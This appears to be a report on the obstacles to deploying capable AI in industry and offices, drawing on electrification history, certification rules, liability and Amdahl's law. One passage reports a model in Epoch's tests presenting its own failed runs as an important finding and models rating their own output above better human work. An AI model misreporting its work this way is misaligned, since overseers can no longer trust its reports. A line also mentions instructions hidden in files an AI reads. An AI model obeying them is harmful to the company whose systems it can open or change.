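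It could also be confidently wrong. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* gives the example of a warranty claim where a service bulletin seems to attribute the fault to sensor drift, but a reviewer notices that the bulletin doesn't cover that unit's serial number. A better model would check the serial number first. Errors like this, where the model overlooks an answer in a document, are the most likely to disappear.

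AI cannot recover readings that nobody stored, which include much of the data from the oil rig in McKinsey's 2015 report. Owners could use AI today to choose which readings to start keeping, but a plant whose pumps rarely fail will still need years to collect examples of failures. A model trained on data from similar pumps elsewhere would shorten the wait, if their owners share that data.

Knowledge that exists only in people's heads is somewhere in between. One practitioner interviewed by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues thought it unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information". Human newcomers also lack information, but they ask colleagues and remember the answers. An AI that learned continually could do the same, so this obstacle would shrink if AI developers solved the continual learning problem Patel describes. Until then, someone has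 to write the knowledge down and keep it current.

### Specialists and training

If AI can do a specialist's work, a shortage of specialists matters less. The best test of this in an industrial firm was small, and its results were discouraging. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, studied four engineers at AKE Technologies, a German company that programs industrial robots. The engineers did six kinds of ordinary task on two days, eight weeks apart. They used an AI agent for half of the tasks on the first day and for the other half on the second.

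The agent didn't make the engineers faster or improve how well the programs worked, except on one task. That task was to write a forward and a backward movement between every pair of positions, which for ten positions means 90 nearly identical routines. On the other tasks, the engineers missed the visual feedback they usually get from a simulated robot. They also gave the agent even trivial changes they could have made themselves.

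The agent was far from the best available. AKE's customers don't allow their data in the cloud, so the agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, on a server with a single graphics processor. A stronger model might have produced a different result, but a firm with this restriction can use a better model only when someone releases an open one that its own hardware can run.

The agent's results improved between the two days. On the first day, the engineers mostly ignored the prepared commands they had to choose from. Fares and Herbold then gave the agent the programming manual and the task descriptions automatically. The engineers also had eight weeks to practise, so it's hard to tell which change helped more. Experience with AI seemed to matter more than experience with robots, though four people are too few to be sure.

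For now, AI has given staff more to learn. Some of this burden will ease as the tools improve, just as nobody at AKE needed to learn the prepared commands the second time. A shortage of specialists was also only part of the problem. In the 2021 survey of American plants, more managers saw no use for AI than named a lack of expertise as the obstacle. The most common obstacle was cost, which partly reflects what specialists charge, so cheaper expertise could also help some of the plants that named cost.

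### How close AI is to an employee's standard

Tests on control code and signal names cover narrow tasks with clear answers. An AI drop-in worker would also have to decide what to do next and recognise when something has gone wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do this in its own work, including research planning and graphic design, and graded them as it would grade its staff.

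*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. An employee would have had to revise work of that quality. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these empty runs as an important finding about those models. A model that made the same kind of mistake in a factory might report a loose cable as a failing motor.

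A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, even though they score nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores are therefore a weak guide to how useful a model is at work, which supports Patel's argument. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so a company can't simply rely on AI to check AI output.

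These results could change quickly. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points from one version to the next. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates this work.

The step from nearly good enough to good enough is also worth more than the steps before it. Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a report but only 40 to check and correct an AI draft, so the draft saves 20 minutes. Once drafts are reliable enough that the analyst can stop checking them, the saving rises to the full 60 minutes, even if the model has improved only slightly. Aschenbrenner's jump in value could happen this way, one task at a time.

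Epoch is in some respects an easy place to use AI, because its work is digital and its staff know the models well. Using AI would be harder in a maintenance department that keeps half its knowledge on paper.

### New companies and new plants

Existing firms may not need to change if new ones can replace them. A new company has no old controllers and no staff to retrain, and it can design its work around AI from the start. McElheran and colleagues' estimates give this some support, since only the older manufacturers lost productivity with early AI.

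But manufacturers don't replace each other quickly. The average firm in McElheran and colleagues' data was about 25 years old. If the number of firms is steady and each is equally likely to close in any year, that age implies about 4 percent are replaced each year, or a third in ten years. The sample left out firms founded after 2012, so the true rate is probably higher. But new firms tend to be small, so their share of output would grow more slowly than their number. New plants are also a minority, and McKinsey estimates that most business IoT deployments take place at existing sites.

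An old plant also has a cost advantage, because its owner has already paid for it. Suppose it makes pumps for €90 each, including €10 for engineering and office work. A rival whose AI did all of that work for free could make pumps for €80, but it would have to charge €95 to recover the cost of its new factory. The old plant's owner could sell at €91 until the machines wore out, so the rival wouldn't drive the plant out of business. The owner could also adopt the same AI in the meantime.

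Software companies can move faster because a new one doesn't have to build a factory. Flutura, a small firm, won a customer that GE had wanted for Predix. But old software also lasts. GE's Proficy outlived Predix, and *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a business planning system with more than 200 clients that has been in use for over two decades. It is written in Visual Basic 6, a programming language from the 1990s. Such clients stay largely because moving is risky and expensive.

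AI could weaken that hold. In the same case study, a coding agent converted parts of two of the system's modules to newer technology, averaging just under five minutes per migration. A company that switches to the new version still has to test it and transfer its data, but rewriting the code used to be a major expense. But the old supplier can use the same agent to modernise its product, so cheaper migration speeds up the spread of new software without necessarily favouring new companies.

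Entrants would gain most if AI workers could pool what they learn, as Patel expects they eventually will. A manufacturer could then open its tenth plant with AI staff that had already worked in the other nine. That would be a large advantage if the plants were alike, but a smaller one if the company had bought old plants from different owners.

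## Causes of delay that capable AI would still meet

An AI that did an engineer's desk work perfectly would still have to wait for a plant to shut down before technicians could reach some of the machines. It also could not rewrite a union contract or take legal responsibility for an accident. Cheaper skilled computer work leaves most such delays in place, because they have little to do with how much of that work a company can get.

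### The normal-technology argument

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that these delays will determine how quickly AI is deployed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet and predicted that its transformative effects would take decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation applies those methods in products, such as a code editor with a built-in model. Diffusion spreads the products through the economy, first as individuals try them and later as companies, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan argues in slides of the same title that each process has its own speed limits. A model can pass the bar exam and still be a poor legal product, because lawyers' daily work differs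 from answering exam questions. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because AI has to learn some things from use in the real world.

Better models would not remove the later limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not causing delays, because earlier software had already made them fast. Suppose an insurer takes 30 days to settle a claim, of which staff spend one day on paperwork and 29 waiting for repair estimates and police reports. An AI that did the paperwork instantly would shorten the process by about 3 percent. Their own example of a persistent obstacle is air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the obvious drawbacks.

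The prediction therefore doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to find their view more convincing because of a disappointing new model, or less convincing because of a breakthrough. Benchmark results can't refute the argument, but this also makes it hard to test, since only fast economic change would count against it. They concede that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

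Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will set the pace of deployment. They also criticize people who treat every obstacle as permanent. For example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years, so Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make the trials faster. If governments can do that, the length of the delay is partly their choice, and it can't be predicted from history alone.

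Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call people with this general outlook "economic skeptics" and point out that such people can expect very capable AI soon and still expect slow change. A 2023 survey of AI researchers is poor evidence of slow diffusion, although its median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 and full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues say the later date includes the time needed for deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible and to ignore adoption. The 69-year gap therefore probably reflects the wording of the questions.

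### How factories electrified

Narayanan's historical example is the electrification of factories. The economist Paul David popularized the comparison with computing in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, in which he tried to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity.

In the 1880s, most factories had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

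Manufacturers probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883. At first they often just replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually each machine its own motor. Only this last system let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and change one department without stopping the others.

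Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the share was just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. The share rose by two to three percentage points a year both before and after 1919, but manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. The share of electric power was a poor guide to its economic value, as was the number of connected devices for industrial IoT.

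Replacing a factory that still worked didn't pay, which David and Wright say caused much of the delay in electrification. Some older plants still used electric motors to turn long shafts in the 1960s, about 80 years after the first factory motor.

Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's 19th-century gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first too small to affect the whole economy.

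### Where the analogy is weak

Factories were slow to electrify partly because electricity was expensive. David and Wright report that adoption gained momentum only after 1914–1917, when the price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially in real terms. A manufacturer who kept a steam engine in 1905 may have done so simply because steam was cheaper, so the time companies needed to reorganize can't explain all of the decades of delay.

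Expensive labour, as well as electricity, contributed to the boom of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave manufacturers a reason to rebuild their factories. If AI makes some kinds of labour cheaper, it might weaken one of the pressures that ended the earlier delay.

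Countries that electrified later did so faster because they could copy a system Americans had already worked out. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. But British manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, so quick adoption did not bring gains like those in the United States. A company that copies a rival's AI system may likewise install it quickly but gain less from it than the rival did.

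Unlike a motor, capable AI could do much of the planning needed to redesign a factory around it. Adopting AI for office work also doesn't require removing shafts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems each week.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that what people do with a product matters more than access to it, which they do not count as diffusion. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. These numbers are old, and better models may have changed how doctors use AI since then.

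David and Wright warned against using electrification to predict the path of computers, because that path would depend on private and political decisions that nobody had yet made. The history supports the claim that old equipment and layouts can delay the benefits of a new technology for decades, but it doesn't show that AI will take as long as the electric motor did.

### Old machines, rare stops and the supply of robots

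Replacing a working machine early makes financial sense only if buying and running the new one costs less than running the old one. Suppose the old machine costs €100,000 a year to run, and a new one designed for AI costs €500,000 and lasts 15 years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the purchase comes to about €58,000 a year, so the new machine has to cut running costs by more than 58 percent to justify early replacement. If AI helps manufacturers design and build machines for half the price, a saving of 29 percent is enough. Better AI can therefore bring replacement forward, but the new machine still has to save much more than if the old one were already worn out.

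Installation then has to wait until the plant stops production. American nuclear reactors shut down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, and refineries typically schedule major maintenance on a unit every three to five years. If engineers finish a design at a random point in a four-year cycle, they wait two years on average. A plant can stop early, but each lost day of production adds to the project's cost. Technology can also reduce the need for stops, as individual motors did by letting a factory change one department at a time. Wireless sensors do this for some machines today.

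Even a company that is ready to install equipment may have to wait for delivery. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, buyers of programmable logic controllers often waited many months. For robots, the longer-term limit is the size of the industry. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024 and 4.7 million in use. Yearly installations had more than doubled in ten years, growing about 9 percent a year. At that rate, tripling the number in use would take just over ten years. If installations grew by 30 percent a year, it would take about six. Both would take longer if owners scrapped some of their old robots.

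These three limits apply to physical work, and office software has milder versions of them. A retailer may ban changes to its systems, for example, but only for the weeks before Christmas. An office that rents its computing power has no machines to replace, although its supplier may have to wait for chips and data centres.

### Certifying software that can vary its output

Some factory software protects people from injury. If a worker's hand crosses a light beam in front of a press, a safety system has to stop the press every time. Engineers call the reliability of such systems functional safety, and the main international standard for it, IEC 61508, defines four levels. For a system that works continuously, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 3 requires fewer than one per ten million.

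Nobody can show this with a short trial. If a system runs for a time *T* without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/*T* with 95 percent confidence. To show fewer than one failure per million hours, a system has to run for three million hours without failing, or about 340 years on one machine. A thousand machines could do it in about four months. For level 3, they would need almost three and a half years. A new version of the AI could behave differently, so the test would have to start again. AI companies release new versions every few months.

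Certification therefore relies heavily on evidence about how engineers designed the software, including a specification of what it should do in each situation. A language model is hard to certify this way because its output can vary. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. It also gives a company that substantially modifies a machine a manufacturer's duties, which could deter some owners from retrofitting.

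A company can avoid much of this by keeping the AI out of the safety system. An AI could choose how a robot moves, while a conventional, certified controller stops the robot whenever someone comes too close. The AI's output can then vary without disabling the protection. An AI can also write a fixed program, which engineers test and certify like any other. The checks still take time, but nobody has to prove that a language model is predictable.

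This kind of certification mainly limits physical work. It matters most where there is no safe way to stop, as with an aircraft in flight or a chemical reaction that keeps producing heat after the pumps fail.

### Liability, access and labour agreements

Legal liability affects office and physical work alike. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The sum was only about C$800, but the ruling shows why a company might keep a person between an AI and its customers. New EU rules treat software as a product, so people injured by a defect in software sold after 9 December 2026 can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence.

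Liability is a financial cost, so AI can overcome this barrier by making fewer serious mistakes. Suppose an AI saves €50 on each decision, and a serious mistake costs €1 million. If it makes such a mistake once in 10,000 decisions, the expected loss is €100 per decision and the company should keep its staff. At one in 100,000, the loss falls to €10 and the AI is worth using. But the company or its insurer must first observe enough decisions to estimate the error rate, which takes much longer when mistakes are rare.

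Some laws forbid a use of AI, and a lower error rate doesn't help until the law changes. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI-enabled legal advice, and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

Security rules limit what an AI may access. American electricity companies must check seven years of a person's criminal history before giving them electronic access to important parts of the grid's control systems. An AI has no such history, so the company would need either a new rule or an approved employee to supervise the AI's access. The employee's time would limit how much the AI could do. In an office, an AI worker needs access to messages and files to learn the job, but an attacker could hide instructions in one of those files. Many companies will therefore restrict what the AI can open or change, even if it is good at the work.

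Labour agreements can also delay both kinds of work, usually for a fixed number of years. The contract between dockworkers and port employers on the American East and Gulf coasts restricts automation and runs until September 2030. In a contract that ran from 2023 to May 2026, Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI. Unions can try to renew such limits, but only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to one. The constraint is broader in Germany, where works councils also influence how employers adopt technology.

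### Managers who keep the decision

A manager may refuse to hand over decisions to AI even when no rule requires a person to make them. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and that nobody seems to have identified an ability that explains the expected growth. The five years passed without the collapse Hinton expected, though a job projection doesn't prove that radiologists will keep their jobs.

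Managers can reasonably be reluctant to let AI make decisions they still have to answer for. How long they stay reluctant depends partly on how quickly the results arrive. If an AI recommends 1,000 spare-parts orders a week, a purchasing manager can compare them with the staff's choices and have useful evidence within a month or two. A chief executive who decides on a new factory once every five years may never see enough cases to judge whether the AI is better. Companies are therefore likely to hand routine office decisions to AI long before large investment decisions, even if the AI is equally good at both.

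In physical work too, a plant manager can safely let an AI schedule inspections and watch the outcome, but will probably want a person to approve a shutdown that costs €1 million a day. Competition could overcome this caution if rivals that delegate more decisions earn visibly higher profits, but it would take at least a few annual reports to show the difference.

### How much faster a whole project gets

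Suppose software tasks take up a share *s* of a project's elapsed time, and AI does them *k* times faster. If the tasks follow one another and everything else takes as long as before, the whole project runs faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The next table gives the result for several values. The shares are illustrative, because nobody has measured them across industry.

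| Software's share of elapsed time (*s*) | AI 3 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

ABB's system for drawing control diagrams achieved roughly a factor of three once people had checked the results. A factor of ten would require AI that needs much less checking.

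A monitoring system for an old plant might take 24 months, with engineers spending 6 months on software and the other 18 going to deliveries, shutdowns, security approval and talks with employees. AI that did the software work ten times faster would cut it to 0.6 months and the whole project to 18.6. That would save about five months, and no further speedup in the software work could bring the saving above six.

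An office project might need 12 months, 9 for software and 3 for legal review and training. The same AI would cut it to 3.9 months. Using office projects to forecast factory timelines would therefore be far too optimistic, and the reverse would be too pessimistic.

The share has to be of elapsed time, not hours of labour. Programming might account for 80 percent of a project's labour, but if engineers do it while they wait for the next shutdown, finishing it early doesn't move the completion date. It still saves money, and a cheaper project may win approval sooner. AI could also shorten some of the waiting, for example by finding a supplier with parts in stock.

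Shortening the waits can save more time than improving the AI. If the plant's owner and regulators cut the 18 months of waiting to 9, the project takes 9.6 months with the tenfold AI. With the old waits, it would take 18 months even if the AI were infinitely fast. This gives some support to Kapoor and colleagues' advice to work on the bottlenecks. It also means that forecasting AI deployment requires forecasting how those bottlenecks will change.

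### Whether rivals, war or new rules would shorten the wait

Governments and companies have sometimes shortened such waits. Vaccines usually take years to pass through clinical trials, but American regulators first authorized a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine would work. The trials still could not finish until enough volunteers had caught the disease, but much of the usual delay proved avoidable.

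War has also sped up factory construction. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941, and by 1944 the plant was finishing about one bomber an hour. That was very fast for a new factory making a product Ford had never made, but it still took about three years, even with a government buyer that cared more about speed than cost. If a government treated AI-run factories as a military priority, it could probably cut a decade of construction to a few years, but not to a few months.

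Ordinary competition is a weaker force. It works well when one company can move ahead of the others, as a software firm can by letting agents write its code, but it does less about limits that apply to every rival, such as a safety standard or a shortage of robots. Competitors may bid up the price of robots without getting many more in the first year. Over several years, the higher price encourages manufacturers to build more robot factories, which AI could help design and run.

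Regulators could also change some rules with little effort, for example by accepting evidence from a whole fleet of identical machines or approving a small update without repeating every test. But if they rush, a serious accident could bring back the old rule or a stricter one, so the fastest route to wide use may include some of the waiting. Emergency speed is also hard to extend to everyone. Regulators could give a handful of vaccines their full attention in 2020, but thousands of plants asking for the same treatment would have to queue.
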